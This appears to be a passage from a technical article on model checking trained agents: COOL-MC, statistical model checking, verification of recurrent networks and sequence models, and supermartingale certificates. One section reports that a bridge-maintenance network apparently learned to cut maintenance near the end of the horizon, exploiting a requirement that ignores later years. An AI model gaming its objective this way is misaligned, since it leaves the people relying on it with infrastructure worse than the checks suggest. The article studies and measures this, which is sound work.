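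COOL-MC starts in the initial state and runs the network once to get its action. It adds the states this action can lead to, with their probabilities, and ignores all other actions. It repeats this for each new state until it finds no more. Storm then solves the linear equations of the resulting Markov chain.

One of the test problems, Frozen Lake, is small enough to work through by hand. An agent starts in cell 0 of a 4 × 4 grid and has to reach a frisbee in cell 15 without falling into a hole:

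| 0 (start) | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5 (hole) | 6 | 7 (hole) |
| 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 (hole) |
| 12 (hole) | 13 | 14 | 15 (frisbee) |

The ice is slippery. The agent moves in the direction it picks with probability 1/3, and in each of the two directions at right angles to it with probability 1/3. It stays where it is if it would otherwise leave the grid. Suppose the network picks these actions:

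| Cell | Action | Possible next cells | New cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Left | 0, 4 | 4 |
| 4 | Left | 0, 4, 8 | 8 |
| 8 | Up | 4, 8, 9 | 9 |
| 9 | Down | 8, 10, 13 | 10, 13 |
| 10 | Left | 6, 9, 14 | 6, 14 |
| 13 | Right | 9, 13, 14 | None |
| 6 | Left | 2, 5, 10 | 2, 5 |
| 14 | Down | 13, 14, 15 | 15 |
| 2 | Up | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| 1 | Up | 0, 1, 2 | None |
| 3 | Up | 2, 3 | None |

The chain contains 13 of the 16 cells. The agent passes next to the holes in cells 7, 11 and 12, but always picks a direction in which it cannot slip into them.

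Let v be the probability of reaching the frisbee from cell 9. From cells 0, 4 and 8 the agent cannot fall and sooner or later gets to cell 9, so the probability there is also v. The same is true of cells 1, 2 and 3. The other cells give the equations

- v = (x₁₃ + v + x₁₀)/3
- x₁₀ = (v + x₆ + x₁₄)/3
- x₆ = (v + x₁₀)/3
- x₁₃ = (x₁₄ + v + x₁₃)/3
- x₁₄ = (x₁₄ + x₁₃ + 1)/3

The solution is v = 14/17 (about 0.824), so the agent falls into the water with probability 3/17 (about 0.176). From cell 10, it reaches the frisbee with probability 13/17 (about 0.765).

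Gross and colleagues trained a network on this problem for 100,000 episodes. COOL-MC calculated that it falls with probability 0.18, always from cell 6 while trying to move left, and that it reaches the frisbee from cell 10 with probability 0.76. The network therefore seems to have learned the policy in the table or an equally good one.

### One run of the network per state

The equations depend only on which action the network picks in each cell. Running the network eleven times gives all of these actions, because there is no action to choose in a hole or at the frisbee. A network with a billion weights would also need eleven runs, though each would take longer. For the check, the network is equivalent to a table of actions, and COOL-MC looks up only the entries it needs.

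Gross and colleagues contrast this with a method that translates the network into an optimisation problem. That method handles continuous environments, whose states can't all be listed, but it works only for some kinds of network, while COOL-MC accepts any kind. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same construction to language models that choose an agent's actions.

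In 2026 Dennis Gross applied the tool to ordering blood platelets for a regional blood bank (*COOL-MC*, 2026), treating patients in intensive care (*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, 2026), and maintaining bridges (another 2026 paper with the main title *COOL-MC*). The table compares the models of these practical problems with two from the 2022 paper, a taxi that must not run out of fuel and an agent that must avoid two moving obstacles.

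| Environment | States in full model | States in chain | Transitions in full model | Transitions in chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 |
| Platelet orders | 1,684,220 | 5,209 | 20,369,593 | 41,987 |
| Bridges | 156,579 | 27,856 | 50,915,203 | 227,468 |
| Sepsis treatment | 717 | 717 | 112,821 | 35,045 |
| Collision avoidance (10 × 10 grid) | 1,077,628 | 1,000,000 | 118,595,768 | 29,256,683 |

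The more the agent's choices determine which states it reaches, the smaller the chain is compared with the full model. The platelet model has a state for every possible mix of fresh and ageing stock, and most of these mixes never arise under a single ordering policy. Under the network's policy, platelets run out within 200 steps (100 days) with probability 0.029.

In the sepsis model, patients can reach any of the 717 states even when the treatment policy is fixed. The obstacles on the grid also move regardless of what the agent does, so the chain has a state for each of the 100 × 100 × 100 combinations of positions. These chains still have far fewer transitions than the full models, because a fixed policy keeps only one action per state.

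Building the chain usually takes much longer than solving it. For the 10 × 10 grid, building took 3,106 seconds and solving took 226 seconds, on a laptop with 8 GB of memory. For an Atari game with about 160,000 reachable states, building took 33 minutes and solving took 0.28 seconds.

Checking a fixed policy saves less work when the policy chooses actions at random, because more states stay reachable. Gross (2025), in *Formal Verification of Noisy Quantum Reinforcement Learning Policies*, extends the method to policies that run on quantum circuits, whose measurements have random outcomes. The program calculates each action's probability in each state, including the effect of an assumed level of hardware noise, and weights the transitions accordingly. The result is exact only if the assumed noise matches the real noise. In his experiments these policies gave every action a positive probability,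 so the chains, with 7 to 496 states, included every state the agent could reach under any policy.

### A network that maintains three bridges

The bridge model has three bridges, each rated from 9 (excellent) to 0 (failed) on a scale that US inspectors use. Each bridge starts at 7, 8 or 9 with equal probability. Every year for 20 years, the agent decides for each bridge whether to do nothing, which is free, carry out minor maintenance (1 unit) or major maintenance (2 units), or replace it (4 units). The agent gets 10 units every four years, and unspent units don't carry over. A neglected bridge loses at most one point a year, and the worse its condition, the more likely it is to lose one.

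Three bridges with four options each give 64 combined actions. An agent with a full budget can afford 63 of them. The exception is replacing all three bridges at once, which costs more than 10 units.

The network has four layers of 512 neurons and about 820,000 weights. Gross trained it on 10,000 simulated runs with proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning method. The agent earned up to one point for each year without a failure, and less the more it spent. He then checked four bad events:

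| Event within 20 years | Probability | States in chain | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bridge fails | 0.0355 | 27,856 | 51.1 s |
| A bridge reaches critical condition (2 or below) | 0.1191 | 13,766 | 20.1 s |
| A bridge reaches poor condition | 0.3616 | 5,174 | 6.5 s |
| The budget runs out | 0.00000117 | 27,033 | 56.6 s |

The chains differ in size because COOL-MC stops exploring a run once the event happens. Bridges reach poor condition much more often than they fail, so many runs in the chain for poor condition end early.

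The first check took about two thousandths of a second per state. Some later checks were much slower. When Gross gave the network a false year within the four-year budget cycle, each check took 30 to 42 minutes, although the chains had at most 27,210 states.

A million simulated runs would give only a very rough estimate of the probability in the last row of the table, because the budget would run out in about one of them on average. Solving the chain takes no longer for a rare event than for a common one.

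The network passes if a bridge may fail with probability at most 0.05, but not if the limit is 0.03. This model is small enough for Storm to check with all its actions, so Gross could also compute the lowest probability that any policy can achieve for each of the four events, which was 0 in every case. A safe policy therefore exists even for the strictest limit, which the network does not meet.

A simple schedule suggests why. If a replaced bridge is as good as new, two well-timed replacements per bridge are enough to prevent any failure for 20 years. That makes six replacements, and the budget covers ten, two in each four-year period.

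Because a check takes little computation, one can also change the network's inputs and check it again. Gross replaced the exact condition of the first bridge with one of three rough levels. The probability of a failure barely changed, from 0.03547 to 0.03542, so this network doesn't need precise ratings for that bridge. The rough levels turn the agent's problem into a POMDP. Finding the best memoryless policy for a POMDP is NP-hard in general, but checking this network is no harder than before.

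Gross and colleagues also describe a way to check several policies at once. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, the program allows every action that the network would choose at any of the three. The result is a small MDP instead of a Markov chain, and Storm computes the best and worst probabilities over the remaining choices. If the worst probability meets the requirement, so does every policy that makes only these choices.

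### Networks written by a language model

In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026), a language model reads the description of the environment and the requirement and writes all the weights of a small network as numbers, so the network is never trained.

This is possible because simple rules can be written directly as weights. A ReLU neuron returns its input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If f is a taxi's fuel level in whole units, then max(0, f − 3) − max(0, f − 4) is 1 when f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can perform this test. More neurons can combine such tests into a rule such as "if the tank is low and the taxi is at the gas station, refuel".

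The program then improves the network in two stages. In the first, Storm computes the best actions in every state, and the language model edits the weights based on where the network's actions differ from them. In the second, COOL-MC checks the network, and if the network fails the requirement, the language model receives the result and tries again.

Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, running each three times per environment. Storm computed the highest probability that any policy can achieve, so the checking and existence questions both have exact answers, up to small numerical errors.

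| Environment | States | Aim | Best possible probability | Networks that achieve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | Reach the frisbee | 0.822 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi | 8,560 | Complete two jobs | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Stock market | 14,551 | Turn a capital of 5 into 50 | 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Taxi, fuel reserve | 6,880 | Complete two jobs, never carrying a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel | 1 | 6 of 6 |
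| Taxi, longer task | 16,496 | Complete three jobs, with the networks written for two | 1 | 4 of 6 |

(For Frozen Lake, the best probability is slightly below 14/17 because this version of the model rounds the chance of moving in the intended direction to 0.33.)

In the first three environments, all 18 networks were optimal before the language models had received any feedback. Each run required the network to come within 0.0001 of the best possible probability, so passing also proved that no policy could do noticeably better.

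Two of the taxi networks chose an optimal action in only 39% of the states, yet completed both jobs with probability 1. Their mistakes were in states where they didn't prevent the taxi from completing either job, such as states it never visits.

The reverse also happened. In one run, the first network met the fuel-reserve requirement with probability 1 although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states. Editing the weights raised that share to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. It still chose a suboptimal action in at most about 110 states, at least one of which must have been on the taxi's route. A taxi that drives left in one cell and right in the next, for example, goes back and forth until its fuel runs out, however good its other decisions are. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the probability was 1 again.

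This was the only one of the 24 runs that needed such feedback. Most errors were found earlier. The language models often miscounted the rows of a weight matrix, for instance writing 33 instead of 32, and the program rejected those answers before any check. Of their 95 answers, 40 had the wrong shape.

The study is small, with networks of at most two layers of 32 neurons. Frozen Lake and the other models are public, so the language models may have seen them or their solutions during training. Neither point affects the checks, because Storm's result does not depend on where the weights came from.

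### Easier than planning

Solving environments this small doesn't require a neural network, because Storm can compute an optimal policy directly from the MDP. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) explains how to extract that policy.

In the sepsis study, Gross first had Storm compute an optimal treatment policy, then trained a network to imitate it. During further training, a safety mechanism replaced every non-optimal action with an optimal one. In the resulting chain, patients survive with probability 0.8751, the highest any policy can achieve. The worst possible policy gives 0.633.

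Gross gives two reasons for training a network anyway. First, Storm's policy is a list of actions for numbered states, whereas the network takes 47 clinical measurements as input and may also handle patients who don't match any state in the model. Second, planning over the whole model isn't feasible for larger environments.

The collision-avoidance problem illustrates the second reason. The full model for the 10 × 10 grid has almost 119 million transitions, and Storm ran out of memory on it. The network's chain has about 29 million, which was just manageable, and the agent avoids a collision for 470.73 steps on average. This is enough to certify that the agent lasts at least 400 steps on average. If the requirement were 500 steps, the network would fail, but this result would not show whether another policy could pass. On a 12 × 12 grid, the network's chain was also too large to check, with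 about 3 million states and 89 million transitions.

Certifying a trained agent is therefore easier than planning because the checker considers only one action per state and skips states the agent never reaches. The search for a good policy happens earlier, during training, which may not find a compliant policy even if one exists. A failed check doesn't produce one either, so the bridge network would need more training or would have to be replaced with Storm's optimal policy. In the weight-writing study, the feedback includes the probability, the network's actions in up to 200 states and one simulated run, but it doesn't identify the harmful actions. The language model has to find them itself, and it may not do so before the program reaches its limit on attempts.

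### Dependence on the model and the requirement

The probability of 0.0355 for the bridges is exact for the model, apart from small numerical errors, but Gross warns that the model's numbers are artificial. He took the deterioration rates for conditions 4 to 7 from an earlier study of a single bridge and constructed the others. The agent in the model also knows the true condition of each bridge, whereas real inspectors can differ by several points when they rate the same component.

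COOL-MC doesn't require any formal relation between the simulator in which a network was trained and the MDP used for the check. If the two differ, the result applies to the MDP. The MDP also includes the tool's conventions. For example, when the bridge network picks an unaffordable action, the simulator substitutes the first available action on a list. A real maintenance office might handle this differently, which would change the chain.

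The sepsis model has similar limits. It comes from about 17,000 hospital records from 2001 to 2012, grouped into a few hundred typical conditions, and its creators say that nobody should base medical decisions on it. The network does very well in this model, but it relies mainly on one input, the amount of fluid the patient received in the previous four hours. Gross suspects that it has learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's condition. That doesn't hurt its results in the model but could go wrong with other patients.

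A result also covers only the requirement that was checked. Two of the six networks written for the taxi's two jobs completed a third job with probability 0. Checking them for two jobs could not have revealed this, because their mistakes occur only after the second job is done.

The bridge requirement has the same weakness, since it ignores everything after year 20. A network that let all three bridges decline to condition 1 by year 20 would still meet the requirement that none of them fails. To test whether the network exploits this, Gross changed its input so that every year appeared to be one of the last four. The probability of a failure within the 20 years rose from 0.0355 to 0.0754. He concludes that the network has learned to spend less on maintenance near the end, when neglect no longer has time to reduce its reward. Part of the increase may instead come from the altered input putting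 the network in situations it rarely or never met in training.

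## Trained agents whose Markov chain cannot be written out

The exact check of a trained network needs a list of every state the agent can reach, and for many agents no computer can store that list. A recurrent network stores its memory of past inputs as a row of decimal numbers that rarely repeats exactly, so nearly every history leads to a new state of the chain. A drone's position and speed vary continuously, so its states cannot all be listed. A model that writes text by choosing one of 2,700 symbols twenty times has about 4 × 10⁶⁸ possible outputs.

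Because the policy is fixed, the process is still a Markov chain. One can study it only indirectly, by sampling its runs, sampling the agent's possible memories, cutting off unlikely branches, or looking for a formula that bounds the outcome in every state at once.

### Running the policy and counting failures

The simplest approach is statistical model checking, which means simulating the agent many times and counting the failures. The program stores only the current state of the current run, so its memory use barely grows with the number of states.

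Suppose the agent fails with unknown probability p, and a fraction p̂ of k independent runs fail. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ ε) ≤ 2e^(−2kε²)

For a margin ε of 0.01 and 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be at most 0.05. This gives k ≥ ln(40)/0.0002, so 18,445 runs are enough, however many states the chain has. The 95% confidence means that if many people each made 18,445 runs, at least 95% of them would get an estimate within 0.01 of the truth.

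When the chain is small, an exact check can take fewer runs of the network than simulation and give a more accurate result. The bridge network from the previous section has to run at most 27,856 times for an exact answer. Simulating 18,445 periods of 20 years takes up to 368,900 runs, unless the program stores the network's earlier outputs, and gives the probability only to within 0.01.

*Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) calls Hoeffding's bound sound but inefficient for this purpose and recommends the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes from the exact distribution of the number of failures. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that this interval always lies inside Hoeffding's. With the Clopper–Pearson interval, about 9,700 runs are enough for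 a margin of 0.01, even in the worst case, when half of the runs fail. If 655 of 18,445 runs fail (3.55%), the Clopper–Pearson interval is about 0.033 to 0.038, while Hoeffding's is 0.0255 to 0.0455.

Ruling out a failure rate above one in a thousand with 95% confidence takes 2,995 runs without a failure. An agent that fails more often than that would complete all of them without failing with probability below 0.999²⁹⁹⁵, which is just under 0.05. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million runs without a failure.

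According to Budde and colleagues, many tools use statistical methods that are wrong more often than their stated error rates allow. For example, the textbook confidence interval approximates the number of failures by a bell curve and has zero width if no run fails. An agent that fails once in a thousand runs on average has about a 90% chance of completing 100 runs without a failure, and the interval for its failure rate then contains only 0.

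Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough is also unsound, even with Clopper–Pearson intervals. The intervals are narrower when the estimate is close to 0, so a lucky streak both lowers the estimate and ends the experiment early.

A requirement without a horizon is also hard to check by simulation, because each run has to end. If the robot on the ledge may wait, the program has to detect that a robot that always waits will never fall. In general this requires storing the visited states, which can take as much memory as listing every state in the model. Budde and colleagues assume that every run eventually enters a single state that it never leaves, which is true of most models in practice.

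As with an exact check, a failure doesn't settle whether a safe policy exists, while a pass shows that one does, though only with the stated confidence. Testing many policies by sampling doesn't settle the question either. Each unsafe policy may pass by luck with probability up to 0.05, so about 50 out of 1,000 unsafe ones could pass. To keep the total chance of error at 0.05 for a million policies, Hoeffding's bound requires 87,522 runs of each, less than five times as many as for one policy. But the total is 87.5 billion runs, and a policy with adjustable numbers has infinitely many variants.

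One can instead use the runs to estimate every transition probability of the MDP, and then reason about all policies at once. Budde and colleagues point out that the memory this needs grows with the square of the number of states, so it loses the main advantage of sampling.

### Sampling the memories of a recurrent network

Simulated runs rarely reach unusual situations. A tester may want to know what a recurrent network does in a particular place, such as next to an obstacle, whatever route it took there. The current observation is then fixed, but the network's memory, a row of numbers, could be any that earlier observations can produce. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) ask what share of these memories lead the network to choose a bad action.

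They prove that computing this share exactly is #P-hard. #P is the class of problems that involve counting the solutions to an NP problem instead of deciding whether one exists. Their proof relies on earlier work that turns logical formulas into neural networks.

A simple version of the idea uses the two-clause formula from earlier sections, (not x₁ or x₃ or x₄) and (x₁ or not x₂ or x₄). The memory holds four numbers between 0 and 1, and a number above 1/2 counts as "true". The part "x₁" gets the value x₁ − 1/2, and "not x₁" gets 1/2 − x₁. Each clause's score is the largest value among its parts, and the formula's score is the smaller of the two clause scores. The formula's score is positive exactly when the formula is true. A small network can compute it, because max(a, b) = a + max(0, b − a) and a ReLU neuron computes the last term.

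Suppose the agent chooses the bad action whenever the result is not positive. Four of the 16 assignments make the formula false, so the agent chooses the bad action on exactly 4/16 of the memories. Computing this share exactly means counting the formula's solutions, so even checking a fixed policy is hard here, although the network makes only one decision.

Marzari and Marchesini therefore estimate the share with a program called RNN-ProVe. While the policy trains, it records which memories occur in which states of the world. It uses these records to train a classifier, a second network that predicts whether a given memory can occur in a given state. To check the policy in one state, the program draws random rows of numbers as possible memories, keeps those the classifier accepts, and counts how often the policy chooses the bad action.

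The stated margin of error has three parts: the classifier's error rate on test examples, a margin for the uncertainty in that error rate, and a margin for the final count. Hoeffding's bound gives the last two. For a total margin of 0.05 at 99.9% confidence, with a classifier that is wrong on 1% of test examples, these two margins can each be 0.02, which takes about 10,400 samples per margin.

The proof of this guarantee seems to confuse two proportions. The theorem is about bad memories as a share of all possible rows of numbers, but the program reports them as a share of the rows that the classifier accepted. In the largest navigation test, the classifier had an error rate of 1.64% and accepted 12.7% of the samples. If that error rate applied to all samples and every error let in an impossible memory, about 13% of the accepted rows would be impossible memories. The estimate could then be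 off by up to 13 percentage points, compared with a stated margin of 2.61.

The estimates look better than this worst case in practice. In the navigation tests, an agent sees only the neighbouring cells of a grid and must avoid obstacles. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten policies per task and compared RNN-ProVe with an older method that used the same classifier but bounds the network's behaviour piece by piece. They also sampled memories without the classifier.

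| Grid | Numbers in memory | Bad share, older method | Bad share, no classifier | Bad share, RNN-ProVe | Stated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 1.00 points |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 1.05 points |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | None within 45 min | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 2.61 points |

On the smallest grid, it was possible to determine exactly which memories can occur. The older method then gave 1.44%, so the classifier hardly changed the result. Without the classifier, most of the sampled memories were ones the agent never has, and the policies looked much worse than they were. On the largest grid, even the stated margin allows a bad share of up to 3.4%, so the result does not certify that the share is below 1%.

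These shares count every possible memory equally, however rarely the agent has it, and the records include detours the agent made while exploring during training. The shares are therefore not collision probabilities. A policy with a bad share of 13% may collide much less often than that, or more often if the bad memories are the common ones.

The same method works for a team. Marzari and Marchesini tested two agents that have to push a box together, and found that the worse of the two failed to push for 1.18% of its memories on a 10 × 10 grid and 1.73% on a 20 × 20 grid. Since both policies are fixed and each agent acts on its own memory, the program can check them separately, a shortcut that isn't available when choosing a team's policies. (The chance that at least one of the two agents fails can be higher than the figure for the worse one.)

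### Cutting off the unlikely branches

A text-generating model takes the text so far and gives a probability for each possible next symbol. If a program picks symbols at random according to these probabilities, the process is a Markov chain whose states are the unfinished texts. Texts only get longer, so the chain has no loops, and only its size prevents us from solving its equations in one pass backwards from the finished texts.

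Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb (2026) build only the likely part of the Markov chain in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models*. Their program drops every next symbol with a probability below 0.5% and every text whose total probability falls below 0.0001, and it stops after 20 symbols. It sends the dropped probability to a special end state, so none is lost. The model checker PRISM then analyses the resulting chain.

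Suppose the finished texts in the pruned chain include good ones with total probability 0.93 and bad ones with total probability 0.02, and the dropped branches have probability 0.05. The dropped texts could all be good or all be bad, so the true probability of a good text is between 0.93 and 0.98, and that of a bad text is between 0.02 and 0.07. This proves that the model writes good texts at least 90% of the time, but not that it writes bad ones at most 5% of the time. Unlike the guarantees from sampling, these bounds hold with certainty. Showing that bad texts are rare requires the upper bound, so finding no bad text in the pruned chain is not enough to show that the model never writes one.

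Spieker and colleagues tested a small model that reads a description of a machine part and writes a sequence of manufacturing steps. Eight versions of the model had learned from between 1% and 70% of the 7,840 possible parts. Each sequence must start with one step that gives the part its shape, followed by any refining steps and then any finishing steps. The model had to get this order right with probability at least 0.9.

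| Share of parts used in training | Accuracy on unseen parts | Average probability of a valid plan in the pruned chain | Average probability dropped | Unseen parts that provably meet the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 47.8% | 0.128 | 0.863 | 0% |
| 10% | 99.7% | 0.845 | 0.155 | 25.2% |
| 15% | 100% | 0.907 | 0.093 | 57.6% |
| 30% | 100% | 0.949 | 0.051 | 97.1% |
| 70% | 100% | 0.974 | 0.026 | 100% |

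The accuracy figures are for a program that always picks the likeliest symbol, so they can be perfect even when the model gives 9% of its probability to other texts. The last column is a lower bound. From the 10% version on, the pruned chains contain no plan in the wrong order, and nearly all the missing probability is in the dropped branches. The 74.8% of parts in the second row that have no proof are therefore undecided, and the model may well meet the requirement for all of them.

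The program can narrow the gap by restoring the most probable dropped branches. After five rounds on a sample of 50 parts, the median dropped probability fell from 0.048 to 0.035 for the 30% version, but only from 0.929 to 0.919 for the 1% version, which spreads its probability over so many unlikely texts that restoring a few makes little difference.

A pruned chain also shows how a model goes wrong. For the part where the 1% version most often gets the order wrong, the most likely faulty plan begins with grinding, a finishing step. This plan has probability 0.0035, so simulation would produce it about once in 286 runs.

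A small version of the existence question arises here, because one can change how the program picks symbols without retraining the model. Lowering a setting called temperature makes likely symbols even likelier. Spieker and colleagues tried five temperatures for the 1% version, and none gave a proof of the requirement for 90% of the parts. The lowest temperature gave one for 78.9%. But if the program writes ten plans at this temperature and keeps one in the correct order, it finds such a plan for practically every part. For example, if each plan is in order with probability at least 0.5, all ten fail with probability at most 1/1,024. This new policy is easy to find because a simple program can check the order of a finished plan.

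A second model, with 87 million weights and about 2,700 symbols, writes chemical formulas. Its pruned chains had 13,150 states on average, and building one took 485 seconds and analysing it took 43. For 110 of the 200 opening strings that Spieker and colleagues tried, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, the average probability was 0.248 for complete formulas and 0.084 for valid molecules, so about two thirds of the complete formulas, by probability, were chemically impossible. The remaining 0.752 was for dropped, overlong or malformed texts, and the dropped and overlong ones could still have become valid molecules. The model therefore often writes invalid formulas, but the analysis leaves a wide range for how often it writes valid ones.

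### Functions that prove a claim about every state

The proof for the sand castle used a table of bounds with one number per state. In a continuous space, a formula can replace the table. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot on a path. The robot starts at distance 10 from its target and stops once the distance is at most 1. Each step takes it 0.01 closer with probability 3/4 and 0.01 further away with probability 1/4.

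Let f(x) = x, the distance itself. Each step changes f by −0.01 × 3/4 + 0.01 × 1/4 = −0.005 on average, wherever the robot is. The robot has 9 units to cover, so it arrives with probability 1, after 1,800 steps on average. A function like f is a certificate because a condition on single steps proves a claim about the whole run. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected value never rises a supermartingale.

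Certificates can also prove safety. Suppose there is a cliff behind the robot, at distance 10.05, so the robot falls once it has taken five more steps back than forward. Let g equal 1 at the cliff and shrink by a factor of 3 for every 0.01 away from it, so g starts at 1/243. A step forward, which has probability 3/4, divides g by 3, and a step back, which has probability 1/4, multiplies it by 3. The expected value of g after one step is therefore 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 3 = 1 times its old value, so it stays at 1/243. Since g is never negative and equals 1 in every run that ends at the cliff, the robot falls with probability at most 1/243, or about 0.004.

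*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes how to find such a function for a complicated system by training a neural network to be the certificate. A learner adjusts the network until the condition holds at a finite set of sampled states. A verifier then uses an SMT solver, a program that looks for numbers satisfying a set of formulas, to search the whole space for a state where the condition fails. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to its samples and adjusts the network again. If the solver proves that there is none, the certificate is valid everywhere.

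Suppose the path has a slope between distances 3 and 7, and that at its steepest point, distance 5, the robot slips back with probability 0.55. The function f(x) = x passes at distances 2, 8 and 9, but the solver finds that f rises by 0.001 on average at distance 5. The learner must now make f nonlinear, so that at distance 5 the step towards the target lowers f by more than 0.55/0.45, or about 1.22, times as much as the step back raises it.

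The same loop can directly address whether a safe policy exists by searching for a policy and a certificate together. The learner adjusts two networks, one that chooses actions and one that serves as the certificate, and the verifier checks the condition for the pair. Abate names FOSSIL as a tool that does this.

In another version, the learner looks only for a certificate, which at least one action must lower on average in every state. Suppose the robot can also crawl, and when it crawls at distance 5, it slips back with probability 0.4. Crawling there lowers f(x) = x by 0.002 on average, so f is again a certificate if crawling works at least as well on the rest of the slope. The policy is then to take an action in each state that lowers f on average. Manganaris and colleagues write that certificates of this kind prove that a suitable controller exists. If the search finds no certificate,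 a safe policy may still exist, because the certificate network may be too small or the search may have stopped too early.

The verifier is the bottleneck because a solver that has to cover infinitely many states must analyze the inside of the networks, while the exact check only looks up their actions. This analysis can be hard. For the network built from a formula, deciding whether the output is ever positive is the satisfiability problem. Manganaris and colleagues report that many verification tools handle only shallow or moderately deep networks of simple types, while current robot policies increasingly use much larger and more complex ones. Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, adds that methods that learn certificates during training need an accurate model of the environment or fully known, differentiable dynamics, or else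 do not scale to large domains. Abate mentions work that uses the training samples instead of a solver to bound the chance that the certificate is wrong. This scales better, but the guarantee is again statistical.

A certificate also depends on the model of the environment. If the slope is missing from the model, f(x) = x passes every check and the real robot still gets stuck. Giacobbe and colleagues propose a monitor that watches the certificate while the robot is moving, betting that the robot slips more often than the model assumes. The monitor starts with a sum of 1 and stakes part of it at each step, gaining 3/4 of the stake if the robot slips and losing 1/4 of it otherwise. It raises an alarm if the sum reaches 20. If the robot slips with probability 1/4, as the model assumes, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 0.05.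 The monitor can check the sum after every step, for as long as the robot runs, without weakening this guarantee.

A gambler who starts on the steepest part of the slope and always stakes half the money reaches 20 after about 26 steps. One who started earlier would arrive there with almost no money, because staking half loses money on flat ground. The monitor therefore splits its starting sum among accounts opened at different times, which makes it slower than 26 steps but lets it detect problems late in a run. In the team's tests, betting strategies that gave more weight to recent observations and nearby states were better at detecting problems confined to one part of the space. Even if there is no alarm, the certificate may be wrong in places the robot has not visited.
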